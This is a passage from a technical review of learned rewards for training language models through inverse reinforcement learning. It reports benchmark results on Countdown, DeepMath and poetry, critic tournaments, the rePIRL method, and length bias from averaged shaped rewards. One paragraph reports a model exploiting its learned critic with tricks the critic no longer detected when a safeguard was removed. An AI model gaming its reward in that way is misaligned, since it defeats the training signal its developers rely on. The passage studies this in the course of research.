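| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 94% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 60% |

The learned reward clearly beats SFT and comes close to the true reward on Countdown, where the critic can check an answer with simple arithmetic. On DeepMath, Cai and colleagues discarded the worked solutions and used only the correct final answers as demonstrations. The critic can therefore work largely by comparing the model's answer with the correct one, which makes it closer to an imperfect answer checker than to a reward inferred from an expert's behaviour.

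A reward that needs the expert's answer also can't score a model on a question no expert has answered, which limits its reuse. A critic that sees one answer at a time wouldn't have this limitation, but the smallest model trained with one scored 36.9% on DeepMath, only about a point above SFT.

The comparing critic can still choose between two of the model's own answers. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and ran a knockout tournament with the critic as judge, which raised the largest model's DeepMath accuracy from 58% to 68%. On Countdown, the model trained on the learned reward reached 75.0% with the tournament, compared with 71.0% for the model trained on the true reward. This is the only result in these experiments where the learned reward beat the true reward. Smoothness is unlikely to explain it, because the model trained on the learned reward had also been trained to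 judge answers, and its single answers were less accurate than the other model's. On DeepMath, training on the true reward still gave higher accuracy after the tournament at all three model sizes.

Training was stable on the maths tasks, but only with several safeguards. Half of the critic's training examples came from a store of all the model's past answers. Without this store, the model cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and after about 300 steps the critic's reward swung wildly. Eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie. It also did this when its written reasoning was removed.

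On poetry, where there is no correct answer, GPT-5 preferred the method's poems to the expert poems in 25% of comparisons, against 6% for SFT. The critic's and the model's rewards oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different steps. The step at which a reward is frozen could therefore greatly change how it trains a new model. Their training experiments, like those with R-AIRL, test only the first claim.

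On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse as training on the learned reward continued. The same happened in a control that used the true reward, so the decline isn't evidence of a fault in the learned reward.

### Reusing the reward on new questions

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to supporting the third claim. They fit a token-level reward to expert solutions in maths and coding, alternately updating the reward and the model. They then use the trained reward to train a model on the test questions themselves, without checking its answers, and report that this matches methods that do check them. They also find that the reward gives a useful early signal when a model trains only on hard problems, where it would rarely earn the true reward for a correct answer.

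These uses are more demanding than reranking. But during fitting, the algorithm also checks whether each of the model's answers is correct and treats the wrong ones differently when it updates the reward, even though the paper presents the method as needing only expert solutions. The results are therefore better evidence for learning from demonstrations and a true reward together on some questions, then transferring what was learned to others, than for learning from demonstrations alone.

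Wu and colleagues average the reward over an answer's tokens to discourage the model from exploiting it, and R-AIRL also averages. Averaging makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it also lets potential shaping change how they rank. Shaping shifts the total reward of every answer to a prompt by the same −Φ(s₀), but dividing by the number of tokens makes the shift depend on length. If Φ(s₀) is 10, the average falls by 0.1 for a 100-token answer and by 0.05 for a 200-token answer, which favours the longer one. A negative potential would favour the shorter one. Demonstrations don't determine the potential, so an averaged reward can favour longer or shorter answers because of an arbitrary feature of the fit.

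A check that takes less work before reusing a reward is whether it can rank two good answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) compares the learned reward's scores for an optimal and a nearly optimal answer to arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to a calculator-like tool. Ranking these answers is harder than telling an expert's answers from an untrained model's, and closer to the choices a model faces late in training. The check doesn't directly test any of the four claims, since no model trains on the reward, but a reward that fails it would be a poor training signal for a model that already answers well.
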